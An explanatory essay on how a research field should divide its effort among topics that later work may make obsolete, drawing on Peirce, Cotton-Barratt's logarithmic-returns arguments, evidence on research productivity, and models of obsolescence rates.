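# How to divide research effort among topics that later work may make unnecessary

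## The allocation problem

A field with a limited number of researchers has to decide how to divide their time among the topics open to them. This allocation problem is harder when later work may make some topics obsolete, meaning that nobody needs their results any longer. For example, a laboratory may spend ten years successfully improving a treatment for a disease that a vaccine then wipes out. Researchers have to choose their topics before they know which ones will become obsolete.

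One obvious policy is to put everyone on the topic most likely to stay needed. Whether that policy is right depends mostly on how the value of research on a topic changes as more of it accumulates.

### Two topics and 100 researcher-years

Suppose a field has 100 researcher-years of effort to spend, say twenty people for five years. Topic A will certainly be needed. Topic B has a 10% chance of still being needed by the time its results would be used. This chance is the survival probability, s, which is 1 for A and 0.1 for B. If B is needed, progress on it is worth as much as the same progress on A, so the two topics have the same value if needed, v.

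Comparing a certainty with a gamble requires expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its chance. A finding on B that is worth 50 if needed and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0, which is 5. The field will get either 50 or nothing, and 5 is the average over many such gambles. Multiplying s by v gives each topic's weight, and A's weight is ten times B's.

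The field also has to know a topic's marginal value, which is the expected benefit of one more unit of effort. This can be very different from the average benefit so far. If the first ten years of work on a topic produce 100 units of benefit and the next ten produce 60, the average over the twenty years is 8 units a year, but the second ten years add only 6 a year. Someone deciding whether to do those second ten years should base the decision on the 6 units a year they would add.

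Under constant returns, every researcher-year adds the same benefit, here 1 unit if the topic is needed, however many years the topic has already received. A year on A then has an expected value of 1 and a year on B an expected value of 0.1. Spending all 100 years on A gives 100, moving ten of them to B gives 90 + 1 = 91, and an even split gives 55. Each year moved from A to B loses 0.9, so B should get nothing, and this would be true even if its survival probability were 99%.

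### When returns diminish

Research on a topic usually has diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of effort adds less than the one before. People tend to solve the easy problems first, and what remains is harder. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes this in *The law of logarithmic returns* as a mainstream but not universal view.

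The table shows an invented case in which the field divides its effort into blocks of ten researcher-years. If a topic is needed, the first block on it is worth 100, the second 60, and so on down to 9 for the tenth. The figures for B are a tenth of those for A because of B's lower survival probability.

| Block of ten researcher-years | Expected value on A | Expected value on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 10 |
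| 2nd | 60 | 6 |
| 3rd | 40 | 4 |
| 4th | 30 | 3 |
| 5th | 24 | 2.4 |
| 6th | 20 | 2 |
| 7th | 16 | 1.6 |
| 8th | 13 | 1.3 |
| 9th | 11 | 1.1 |
| 10th | 9 | 0.9 |

The first nine blocks should go to A, since each adds at least 11 there and no block adds more than 10 on B. The tenth would add 9 on A but 10 on B, where nobody has worked yet. So the best plan in whole blocks is 90 years on A and 10 on B, for a total of 324, compared with 323 for putting everything into A.

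That is a gain of one unit, about a third of one per cent. Smaller blocks would increase the gain somewhat, because the first year on B is worth more than the tenth. But spending too many years on B loses far more than the hedge gains. Twenty years on B reduce the total to 319, and an even split reduces it to about 279.

The general rule follows from asking when a plan can no longer be improved. If one more year on B would add more than the last year on A, the field should move a year from A to B. If it would add less, the move should go the other way. The shuffling stops only when the marginal values of the two topics are equal. In symbols, let f(x) be the benefit from x years on a topic if it is needed, and f′(x) the benefit of one more year at that point. With a years on A and b on B, the field wants to make f(a) + 0.1 × f(b) as large as possible while a + b stays at 100. The best division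 satisfies

f′(a) = 0.1 × f′(b).

In cases where B is needed, the last year spent on B should add ten times as much as the last year spent on A. Doing less work on B achieves this because it leaves B's easy problems unsolved.

The equation has a solution only if returns fall far enough. In the running example, A's marginal value has to drop to less than a tenth of its starting level before the field runs out of researcher-years. Suppose the successive blocks were worth 100, 95, 90 and so on down to 55. Although these returns diminish, A's tenth block is still worth 55 and B's first only 10, so all 100 years go to A. B would need a survival probability above 55% to get its first ten years.

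Giving ten years to B raises the field's expected total, so the case for it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. An investor who spreads money over many shares, by contrast, usually accepts a lower average return in exchange for less variation. The decision to work on B will usually look like a mistake afterwards, because nine times out of ten B becomes obsolete and the field ends up with 314 units when it could have had 323.

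The rule can also go wrong when returns rise before they fall. Suppose the first ten years on B only train people and build equipment, and are worth nothing by themselves, while the second ten are worth 100 if B is needed. With a survival probability of 30%, twenty years on B have an expected value of 30, which is more than the 20 lost by taking the last two blocks from A. But a planner who looked only at the next ten years would compare 0 for B with 9 for A and never start on B. When a topic needs this kind of preparation, the planner has to compare whole programmes.

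### Peirce's economy of research

Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher who was measuring gravity for the United States Coast Survey, worked out the equal-marginal-value rule for research in 1879. His *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research*, in *Volume 7* of his collected papers, is about how to get the most valuable addition to knowledge from a given amount of "money, time, and energy."

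Peirce measured progress by the probable error of a result, the margin within which half of all errors fall. Halving it takes four times as many independent observations. Reducing the error is useful because people who are unsure of a quantity have to do more than is necessary in order to be safe, but once the error is small, there is little wasted effort left to save. Each further improvement therefore takes more work and brings less benefit. Peirce's example was the chemist Wollaston, who made discoveries of the first importance with some test tubes on a tea-tray, while a thousand later chemists with elaborate equipment could no longer make discoveries as interesting.

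Peirce called the ratio of added utility to added cost the "economic urgency" of a problem. The most urgent problem gets all the effort until its urgency falls to the level of the next one, and then both get effort at rates that keep their urgencies equal. A third joins when their urgency falls to its level. For two problems, Peirce showed the solution on a graph. He plotted the urgency of one study from the left end of a line as long as the total budget and the urgency of the other from the right end. The point where the curves cross marks how the budget should be split. In *§23. Economy of Research*, he put the same rule in ordinary language, saying that the researcher should begin with the "most remunerative" study and continue it until another is equally remunerative.

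His formula makes a question's urgency proportional to between the third and fourth power of the probable error. Doubling the probable error therefore multiplies the urgency by eight to sixteen, whereas doubling the value of the answer only doubles it. This is a strong argument for working on questions that few people have studied.

The Note has no term for obsolescence, but multiplying the value of a solution by its survival probability adds one. When Peirce's formula is rewritten in terms of effort, marginal value is inversely proportional to total effort raised to a power of 1.5 to 2. If A and B both follow that curve and cost the same to study, B's share of the 100 years is between 18 and 24, well above the 10 in the table. The curve also guarantees every topic some effort, because urgency rises without limit as effort approaches zero. This guarantee should not be taken literally, because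 Peirce counted only from the point where the initial expenses "are once paid".

Peirce used the method on his own instruments. A reversible pendulum swings with its heavy end up or down, and an experimenter with a fixed amount of time must divide it between the two positions. He found that, without certain disturbing influences, the time in each position should be proportional to the distance between the pendulum's centre of mass and its support, so the less informative position still gets some of the time.

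In later reflections, printed in the same volume, Peirce was more cautious about the smooth curves. He called the laws of the economy of research "mere general tendencies" and thought the usefulness of further knowledge followed a saw-toothed line, because now and then a small advance, like Rayleigh's on the density of nitrogen, proves very valuable. He still advised that research with trained people and working equipment should continue while those last, but that new money should go mostly to opening new fields, which would probably be more profitable and would stay profitable longer.

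According to Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013), the Note went almost unnoticed until the philosopher Nicholas Rescher took it up in the 1970s, although *Operations Research* had reprinted it in 1967. Economists now call Peirce's "urgency" marginal utility. He was using the concept less than a decade after Carl Menger and Stanley Jevons introduced it to economics. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, holds that one can make a case for the Note as the first piece of modern scientific research in all of economics.

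### The Oxford work of 2014 and 2015

The chance that research will prove unnecessary became a prominent concern in work on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute considered someone who spends a decade working on a distant danger. She may have picked the wrong danger or the wrong approach, others might have done the work anyway, or later tools might have made it much easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done now had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He preferred to spend the early years building up people and resources and choosing a direction, with some early research where it helped with those aims.

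B's value is also multiplied by a tenth. If returns were constant, that would decide the question, and nobody should do the early research for its own sake. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, took diminishing returns into account. He multiplied the probability of facing a problem by the chance that one more unit of work would solve it, and observed that an unlikely case can still deserve effort if little other work will have gone into it. He applied this to artificial intelligence that arrives early or late, and suggested a portfolio of separate efforts instead of a single bet. He also recognized that people might resist this, because it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will very likely look like a waste afterwards.

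### What the answer depends on

In the examples where B had a 10% chance of being needed, its share of effort ranged from zero to almost a quarter, entirely because the shape of the returns differed. Most later writers assume logarithmic returns, where each doubling of total effort adds the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt also assumed this, but warned that his conclusions could change substantially if returns declined at a different rate.

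The survival probability also has to be estimated, and the estimate is usually a guess. In the table, B should get its first ten years once its chance of being needed passes 9%, and the running example is just above that threshold. B should get a second ten years at about 18% and a third at about 33%. An estimate of 5% to 20% is therefore consistent with anything from dropping B to giving it a fifth of the field.

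The best allocation also depends on other people's work. If another group has already put ten years into B, the easy problems there are solved, and ten more years would add 6, compared with 9 on A, so the field should not work on B. The same is true if the other group has yet to spend its ten years but will do so before anyone needs the results.

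## Why returns to research may be logarithmic

Returns on a topic are logarithmic when x researcher-years produce a benefit of k × ln(x) plus a constant, where ln is the natural logarithm and k reflects how much the topic has to offer. One more year then adds about k/x, so the next year adds half as much after 100 years of work as after 50, and a tenth as much as after 10. Cotton-Barratt calls this a law only in the loose sense of a good first approximation. He gives two arguments for it, one about a single problem of unknown difficulty and one about a field containing many problems.

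### One problem of unknown difficulty

Suppose that a problem takes D researcher-years to solve and that any smaller amount of work achieves nothing. If planners knew D, they would spend either D researcher-years or none. But Cotton-Barratt is concerned with problems like building an economical fusion reactor, where people may not know D even to the nearest factor of ten. Giving a laptop to every child is also hard, but somebody could estimate the cost fairly well. He suggests a rough test for this kind of ignorance, which is that there should be no number X for which one is more than 30% confident that D lies between X and 10X.

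Anyone who passes this test must spread their belief over more than three powers of ten. Unless they have particular solutions in mind, they also have little reason to think one difficulty is much more likely than another of similar size. A graph of their belief on a logarithmic scale, where 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally far apart, will therefore be wide and fairly smooth. Cotton-Barratt replaces the middle of this graph with a flat line from x, the smallest plausible difficulty, to y, the largest. In his example, the line is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

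The rest is arithmetic. The chance that z years of work will be enough is the fraction of the line that lies below z:

chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

If x is 1 researcher-year and y is 10,000, there are four powers of ten between them and each gets a quarter of the belief. Ten years of work have a 25% chance of solving the problem, 100 years have a 50% chance and 1,000 years a 75% chance. A doubling covers the same distance on the logarithmic scale wherever it starts, so every doubling adds 7.5 percentage points. Going from 100 years to 200 adds 7.5 points, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000, although the second step costs ten times as much. Near z, a single extra year adds a chance of

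1 / (z × ln(y/x)),

which is about 0.11 percentage points at 100 years and 0.011 at 1,000. Multiplying by the value of a solution gives k/z. The wider the range of plausible difficulties, the smaller k becomes, because each doubling then covers a smaller part of it.

These are the chances before any work starts. A team that has spent z years without success knows that D is greater than z, which raises its chance of success in the next year to 1/(z × ln(y/z)). In the example, that chance is 0.22% after 100 failed years and 0.13% after 200, so it falls by a factor of 1.7, where the logarithmic rule gives 2. After about 3,700 years it starts to rise, because the team is running out of difficulties that it considered possible. This rise is an artifact of the sharp cut-off at y, and a team that had failed for 9,000 years would more sensibly conclude that y was too low.

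A person with no idea of the scale could not offer a cut-off. Cotton-Barratt represents this extreme ignorance with a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very high difficulties and which Fallenstein and Mennen had earlier proposed for the problem of building general-purpose artificial intelligence. After z years without success, the chance that the next year solves the problem is α/z, where α is larger when the tail is thinner. This has the same 1/z factor as before, but the chance that the problem is still unsolved at z also shrinks as z grows. For someone planning in advance, the expected value of later years therefore falls faster than 1/z. Returns are exactly logarithmic under the flat line for a planner who divides up the effort beforehand, and under the Pareto distribution for a team that has already failed and is deciding whether to go on.

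Mathematics provides a partial check on whether difficulties are spread this widely. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) uses the dates when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were proposed and resolved. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years closely fits how long the conjectures stayed open, so mathematicians resolve about 0.6% of the open conjectures each year. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount of mathematical work grows by 3% a year. Total effort then doubles about every 23 years, and each doubling resolves about 13% of the conjectures still open. This is roughly the Pareto pattern, with α near 0.2. The check is weak because the sample includes only conjectures that people remember as notable, and AI Impacts warns that such biases probably distort the result.

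The line is also flat only over a limited range. If a project contains an unknown part plus a predictable part that takes 1,000 researcher-years, the first 1,000 researcher-years have no chance of finishing it. At the upper end, researchers may know a slow, reliable method that would take 100,000 researcher-years. Their belief then has a spike at 100,000, and returns near the spike are much better than logarithmic. The lower end matters more for a topic that nobody has worked on yet. The first hour of work on such a topic may well be worth nothing, but k/x rises without limit as x shrinks towards zero, which would make that hour almost infinitely valuable.

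### A field with many problems

Logarithmic returns in the single-problem case exist only in expectation. Afterwards, the record will show a long stretch of nothing and then a solution. Cotton-Barratt therefore asked when a whole field would show logarithmic returns in its actual results, and he needed three assumptions:

- The difficulties of the field's problems spread fairly evenly over several powers of ten.
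- The benefit of solving a problem has no significant correlation with its difficulty.
- No single discovery is worth far more than the next best.

He also restricts the argument to problems that differ from one another and that people need to solve only once. Proofreading a long book doesn't qualify, because each page takes about as much work as the last.

Suppose a field has ten problems that take about 1 researcher-year each, ten that take 10, ten that take 100 and ten that take 1,000, and that every solution is worth the same. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, the first ten take 10 researcher-years in total, the first twenty take 110, the first thirty take 1,110 and all forty take 11,110. Each further group of ten adds the same benefit but multiplies the total effort by roughly ten, so the total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of effort.

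The argument still works if benefits vary independently of difficulty, because the average benefit in each group is then about the same. But if a problem that is ten times harder is also worth ten times as much, every researcher-year produces the same benefit and returns don't diminish. If the easiest problems are also the most valuable, which Cotton-Barratt thinks is sometimes true, returns diminish faster than logarithmically. When one discovery dominates the field, progress comes in one large jump, and he recommends returning to the single-problem model.

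Researchers usually know something, but not everything, about which problems are easy. If they knew the benefit of solving each problem and the effort it required, they would start with the highest ratio of benefit to effort and work downwards. These ratios also spread over several powers of ten, provided that benefits vary less than the effort required, so the counting argument still works, though perhaps over a different range of total effort. If researchers knew nothing about the problems, they would have to work on all of them at once and divide their time equally. They would still solve the easiest problems first, but only after spending as much time on each of the harder ones.

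Cotton-Barratt tried this parallel strategy in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest has difficulty 1 and each later problem is 1.05 times as hard as the one before, so the hardest has difficulty 125. Solving them all takes 2,610 units of effort. (He gives 2,484, which is the sum for 99 problems.) The table compares his results with the logarithmic prediction and with what happens when researchers solve the same problems from easiest to hardest.

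| How the field works | Fall in marginal value from 200 to 1,000 units of effort | Fall from 1,000 to 2,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic prediction | factor of 5 | factor of 2 |
| Easiest problems first | factor of 4.6 | factor of 2.0 |
| All problems in parallel | factor of about 4 | factor of about 1.4 |

Returns stay close to logarithmic when researchers work from the easiest problem to the hardest. When they work on the problems in parallel, marginal value falls more slowly, and the gap widens as fewer problems remain. They solve 16 problems after 200 units, 58 after 1,000 and 81 after 2,000. Each of the 19 problems left then receives a far larger share of every new unit than it did when there were 100. Cotton-Barratt also tried 200 problems, again with each 1.05 times harder than the last. The difficulties covered a wider range, and more problems remained unsolved at 2,000 units.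 Marginal value fell by a factor of 1.9 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, almost the factor of 2 that logarithmic returns would give.

He doubts that the discrepancy matters much in practice. It arises because the list of problems gets shorter, whereas in most fields more work raises more questions. He allows that the classification of finite simple groups, a project in algebra with a fixed end, may have been an exception. Another would be a topic with a short, definite list of questions, where a planner should expect returns to decline more slowly than logarithmic returns until the list runs out, then drop to zero.

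### What the history of research shows

Rescher had inferred logarithmic returns from the data. In *Scientific Progress* (1978), he argued that first-rate discoveries had accumulated at a steady pace while the resources for science grew exponentially. Resources that grow exponentially double at regular intervals, so a steady pace of discovery means that each doubling brings the same number of first-rate discoveries. Rescher explained this by arguing that scientists are limited by their instruments, but Cotton-Barratt thinks that explanation applies only in fairly restricted areas. In *Epistemetrics*, Rescher later named the rule after the historian Edward Gibbon.

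This evidence can rule out some curves, but it can't easily distinguish others from a logarithm. Suppose resources grow by 5% a year for thirty years. If discoveries increased with the square root of resources, the number per year would roughly double, and historians would notice. If they increased with the tenth root, the number per year would rise by only about 16%, which would be hard to tell apart from the constant number per year that logarithmic returns would produce, particularly when somebody has to decide which discoveries count as first-rate.

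Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested Rescher's rule on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, using the number of contributors to a discipline as the input and the number of first-rate contributors as the output. He confirmed that output grows more slowly when the standard for counting it is higher. He also found that the rule held except in the early phases of the disciplines, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. Doubling the effort on a topic reduces its marginal value by about 29% under a square-root law, compared with 50% under a logarithmic one.

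This exception matters for allocation because topics that few people have studied are often young. If returns in young topics follow a square root, they diminish more slowly than most of the later models assume, which changes the best share of effort for each topic. However, the exact curve is hard to rely on because the relation between manpower and first-rate contributors fluctuated strongly over time, which Wagner-Döbler took as a sign that scientific progress is cyclical. Also, as Cotton-Barratt points out, nobody knows how well a count of first-rate contributors tracks progress. When Wagner-Döbler looked instead at new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics, he saw constant or increasing returns.

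Cotton-Barratt's main example is medicine. The number of newly approved drugs in the United States has risen roughly linearly, while the resources for finding them have grown exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, but so could stricter approval rules or more expensive trials, and he acknowledges that running out of easy discoveries may not be the whole explanation. The number of approvals is also a poor measure of benefit, since a drug that cures a disease counts the same as one that slightly improves on an existing treatment.

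Where progress has been steady, a planner can use its rate to estimate k. Cotton-Barratt supposes that medical research grows by 3% a year and adds six months to healthy life expectancy every decade. Each 3% increase in total resources then goes with an extra 0.6 months. A doubling takes a little over 23 such increases, so if returns are logarithmic, it adds about 14 months.

The best-known recent evidence comes from an economics paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared the number of researchers working on various products and industries with the growth that resulted. It found that research productivity, measured as growth per researcher, was falling sharply in almost every case it examined. The most famous case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Keeping this up now takes more than 18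 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), which discusses an earlier version of the paper, reports a similar pattern for crops. Crop research grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the measure, while soybean yields kept growing at about 1% a year and the growth of corn yields, at around 3%, appeared to be slowing.

Whether this supports a logarithm depends on how one measures the benefit. Chip density has doubled at a fairly regular pace while the number of researchers has grown exponentially, so if each doubling of density is worth the same, returns have been roughly logarithmic. But if each added transistor is worth the same, returns have increased enormously, since one doubling today adds far more transistors than all the doublings of the 1970s together. Slate Star Codex defends measuring progress in percentages, arguing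 that each discovery improves a chip by some percentage. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the same research, questions why percentages should be the benchmark.

Cotton-Barratt states the percentage assumption explicitly when he applies his law to manufacturing, where costs tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. He supposes that the effects of breakthroughs multiply, so two breakthroughs that would each halve the cost reduce it to a quarter when combined. If each doubling of effort brings the same number of breakthroughs, it also brings the same percentage fall in cost. For someone dividing a field's effort, the right measure of progress is the outcome the research is meant to improve. If a safety test halves the number of accidents and a later one halves it again, the later test prevents fewer accidents, even if it is just as impressive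 technically.

Other economic studies support diminishing returns but don't identify a particular curve. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to increasing research inputs. One possible reason is that researchers who work at the same time interfere with one another's work or duplicate results. Unlike the exhaustion of easy problems, this effect depends on how many people work at once. It would be smaller for 20 people working for five years than for 100 people working for one year, though both provide 100 researcher-years.

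Some studies even find increasing returns. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research*, an incomplete review of eight studies, includes two that compare countries. One found increasing returns for more than two thirds of its sample, and the other for every country except the United States. The results for universities were mixed. But these studies measure whether large institutions produce more papers, citations or patents per unit of input than small ones. A large country can spread its researchers over more topics, so it can have increasing returns overall even if each topic has diminishing returns.

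The historical evidence for diminishing returns is therefore fairly strong. It also makes the logarithm a reasonable summary for mature fields, if one counts only first-rate results or percentage improvements. It is much less informative about young fields or total benefit.

### When planners know more about the problem

The single-problem argument assumes ignorance about the problem, so information about the problem can overturn it. When COVID-19 emerged, nobody had yet spent money on developing and distributing a vaccine against it, but people knew the approximate scale of the task. Obviously, $2 million could not pay for delivering vaccines to billions of people, while an extra $100 billion might make a large difference. Strictly logarithmic returns would have wrongly implied that the step from $1 million to $2 million would help as much as the step from $100 billion to $200 billion. The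 flat line therefore should not have extended down to $1 million.

One could reply that early spending can attract later spending. A first million dollars that leads governments to spend billions has a high expected value even though it could never solve the problem alone. This may justify the logarithm for an obscure disease, but not for COVID-19, because governments were certain to spend far more than $2 million whatever the first researchers did. The better response is to drop the logarithm when there is good information about costs. Cotton-Barratt offers his model as a starting point for people who don't know where to begin, and says they should not use it blindly. People are in that position more often with basic research than with vaccine delivery.

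Even complete ignorance can lead to different curves. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) describes uncertainty about whether an outcome is almost inevitable, almost impossible or somewhere in between. In this model, each unit of effort shifts the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a constant amount c. One unit then raises a probability p by about c × p × (1 − p), which is about 0.01c at p = 1% and 0.25c at 50%. For a problem that looks nearly hopeless, each unit of effort therefore adds more than the last until success is as likely as not, and then returns diminish.

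How much a unit of effort adds also depends on the kind of uncertainty. If the underlying chance is known to be 50%, one unit adds 0.25c. If it is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, the average is still 50%, but one unit adds only about 0.01c because the outcome is nearly settled in both cases. Cotton-Barratt's model has a milder version of this effect, since k falls when the range of possible difficulties widens. Its spread of belief over difficulty makes sense if a problem needs a fixed but unknown amount of work, while the log-odds model is a more natural fit for an outcome that many other forces influence, such as a vote.

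### When a few ideas are worth far more than the rest

In simple cases, one can calculate the returns to research that consists of thinking about a problem without collecting new data. Suppose a researcher produces n independent ideas and keeps the best. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best idea is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 ideas, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of ideas adds less than the one before, so returns are slightly worse than logarithmic. For any distribution in which extremely good ideas are rare enough, the expected quality of the best idea grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

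Some distributions have much heavier tails. If the chance that an idea is better than q falls in proportion to 1/q², the quality of the best idea grows with the square root of the number of ideas, so 100 times as many ideas produce a best idea about ten times as good. Returns then diminish much more slowly than they would if they were logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt excluded this case by assuming that no discovery is worth far more than the next best, which looks doubtful in some sciences.

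These better returns depend on the researcher recognizing the best idea among thousands without effort or error. If testing an idea takes a year of experiments, the number of experiments limits progress and extra thinking adds little. Returns become logarithmic again when research requires planning several steps ahead and each step adds about the same value. With ten options at every step, there are 100 two-step plans and 1,000 three-step plans, so each further step takes ten times as much search. Good judgement about which options to ignore may reduce the ten to three, but each further step would still triple the search.

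### Easy and hard ideas

A model from 2026 has returns that diminish faster than a logarithm. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, wanted to describe what happens when AI agents, meaning AI systems that work through a task on their own, join human researchers in improving a piece of software. Both authors work at METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems. They compare ideas to apples on a tree. Humans can reach all of the apples, but agents can reach only a fraction λ of them, the ones nearest the ground. If H is the spending on humans and M the spending on agents, and r and q are the rates at which each finds apples, the share of apples still on the tree is

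λ × exp(−rH − qM) + (1 − λ) × exp(−rH).

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

Suppose that agents can reach only the low half of the apples, and that with each unit of spending they find 5% of the low apples still left. With the first 20 units, they find 32% of all the apples. Doubling the spending to 40 units adds 12 percentage points, the next doubling adds 6 and the one after that adds 1. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling would add the same amount, but here agents can never find more than 50% of the apples. Suppose also that humans can reach the whole tree but find only 1% of the remaining apples per unit. The best plan is then to spend the first 28 units on agents and everything after that on humans. At 28 units, agents and humans would find about the same number of apples with the next unit. This is the equal-marginal-value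 rule applied to two kinds of worker.

Cunningham and Shetty support this picture with examples from AI research between 2024 and early 2026. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, human researchers invented a training method called Muon that cut the time by 21%. Two records set with help from AI systems cut it by about 1% each, using standard programming techniques. They estimate that an agent's contribution to such problems is worth between a week and a month of professional work, and stress that running the agent twice does not produce twice as much. These estimates will soon be out of date, because a better agent has a larger λ. In the model, each new generation of agents makes a burst of progress and then slows down.

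Returns fall sharply in the apple-picking model because it assumes, for simplicity, that all the apples within an agent's reach are equally easy to find, so the agents use them up at a constant percentage rate. Cotton-Barratt's fields have problems of very different difficulty. If the model included many groups of apples, with rates of discovery spread evenly over several powers of ten, researchers would exhaust one group after another and total returns would again be roughly logarithmic. The model therefore describes cases where difficulties cover a narrow range, which may be true of routine improvements to a well-understood program but is less plausible for a whole research field. Cunningham and Shetty also leave out the possibility that a human discovery creates new easy ideas for the agents, which would slow the fall in returns.

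They do, however, identify a difficulty for any model in which the value of another year of research on a topic depends only on how many years the topic has already received. Two topics may have had equal amounts of progress, one from agents that solved all the easy problems and the other from humans who solved some at every level from easy to hard. Another run of the agents would add almost nothing to the first topic but could still make good progress on the second.

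## How later work makes a topic unnecessary

The shape of the returns determines how much progress another year of work produces, but not whether anyone will need that progress. Later work can make a topic unnecessary even if its results are correct and people have used them for years.

### Three routes to obsolescence

Sometimes a problem disappears because people choose another technology. Early electronic computers contained thousands of vacuum tubes, which burned out, so engineers put a lot of work into making tubes that lasted longer. Once manufacturers switched to transistors, computer designers no longer needed this research, though its findings were still true and makers of radio transmitters could still use them.

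In other cases, people still want the answer but get it from a more general method. Researchers in natural language processing, which tries to make computers handle human language, used to build separate systems to translate a text, summarize it or decide whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative emotion. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, can now do many of these tasks from a typed instruction. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, used to focus on classifying emotions. In an oral history by Quanta Magazine (2025), he said that such questions had become peripheral to the field.

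Better tools can also make work very cheap to repeat. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a work on inferring the structure of stars from their pulsations, describes a parallel computer built specially for this purpose. Soon after the builders finished it, processors were four times as fast, and a smaller, cheaper machine with only 16 of them could have done the same job. If computing speed doubles every 18 months, the cost of a fixed calculation falls by a factor of about 1,000 in fifteen years. By then, repeating the calculation may be easier than finding the old results.

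To estimate the chance that a problem will disappear, a planner has to predict which technology people will choose. The chance that a general method or a better tool will take over depends instead on how quickly the method or tool is improving. One possible future tool is automated alignment research, in which AI systems would do some of the work of making AI safe.

### Replaceable work and work that others build on

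Work can also look unnecessary because somebody else would have done it later. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it first. The original researcher may then contribute very little, but mathematicians still want the solution, so the topic isn't obsolete.

The two situations differ in how much the field gains from doing the work now. Suppose a result is worth 10 units a year, and another group would have spent ten researcher-years to reach it five years later. Doing the work now provides the result five years sooner, which is worth 50 units, and frees the other group's ten researcher-years for something else. If a change of technology instead makes the result useless after five years, doing the work now is also worth 50 units, but it frees nobody's time, because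 no one would have done the work later. A planner who confuses the two situations will therefore undervalue work that another group would have done later.

People also tend to call work obsolete when later researchers have built on it. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a design for neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. Google's BERT, a language system from 2018, used this design and broke many records before larger transformers overtook it. The original 2017 system is long out of date, but its central idea is still in use. The value of early work in such cases depends on how much later or more expensive the work that followed would have been without it. This depends partly on whether later work adds to the early results or multiplies them.

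### From yearly rates to survival probabilities

A topic's survival probability s is defined only for a particular use of its results at a particular time. For example, research on longer-lasting vacuum tubes was much more likely to still be needed after ten years in radio than in computing.

The simplest way to include the date is to assume that a topic becomes obsolete at a constant yearly rate d. In a short period of h years, a topic that is still needed then has a chance of about d × h of becoming obsolete. To survive for T years, it has to get through T/h such periods, which has a probability of (1 − dh) multiplied by itself T/h times. As the periods get shorter, this approaches

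s = e^(−dT).

If later work makes topics unnecessary at a rate of 5% a year, a topic has a 78% chance of surviving five years, a 61% chance of surviving ten and a 37% chance of surviving twenty. At 35% a year, the chances are 17%, 3% and 0.1%. In the running example, Topic B's 10% chance of surviving corresponds to a rate of about 23% a year if people would use its results after ten years.

Planners rarely know d, and using the average of its possible values underestimates a topic's chance of surviving. Suppose d is equally likely to be 5% or 35% a year. The chance of surviving ten years is then the average of 61% and 3%, or 32%. Using the average rate of 20% would give 14%, which is too low because most of the chance of survival comes from the case in which d is 5%. For the same reason, a topic that has already survived ten years probably has a low d. In this example, the chance that d is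 5% rises from 50% to 95%.

The formula e^(−dT) applies to results that people will use at one particular date, such as the launch of a spacecraft. Many results are useful from the start and remain so until they become obsolete. Let v now be the benefit per year while the topic is needed, and let r be the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later benefits count for less. A benefit t years from now then has an expected value of v × e^(−rt) × e^(−dt). Adding this up over all future years gives

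weight = v / (r + d).

Obsolescence therefore reduces a result's value in the same way as a higher discount rate. If the discount rate r is 3%, a topic with an obsolescence rate of 5% has a weight of v/0.08, or 12.5v, and one with a rate of 35% has a weight of v/0.38, or about 2.6v. Under logarithmic returns, the marginal values are equal when the topics receive effort in proportion to their weights. Out of 100 researcher-years, about 17 should therefore go to the less durable topic and 83 to the more durable one.

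That share depends heavily on when the results become useful. If the research takes two years to produce anything, the less durable topic's share falls from 17% to about 10%, because that topic is more likely to become obsolete during the delay. If people will use the results only at a single date ten years away, its share falls to about 5%. If the results are useful from the start, a higher discount rate of 10% raises its share to 25%, because the planner then cares mostly about the early years, when both topics are probably still needed.

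### What economists have measured

Economists have estimated how quickly knowledge loses its value, mostly by studying patents. Caballero and Jaffe (1993), in *How High Are the Giants' Shoulders*, used a random sample of 12,592 patents granted in the United States between 1975 and 1992, with over 80,000 citations to earlier patents. They treated citations as a sign that inventors were using older ideas. On this measure, the usefulness of old knowledge for new inventions fell by an average of about 7% a year over the twentieth century. The rate rose from about 3% at the start of the century to between 10% and 12% in 1990.

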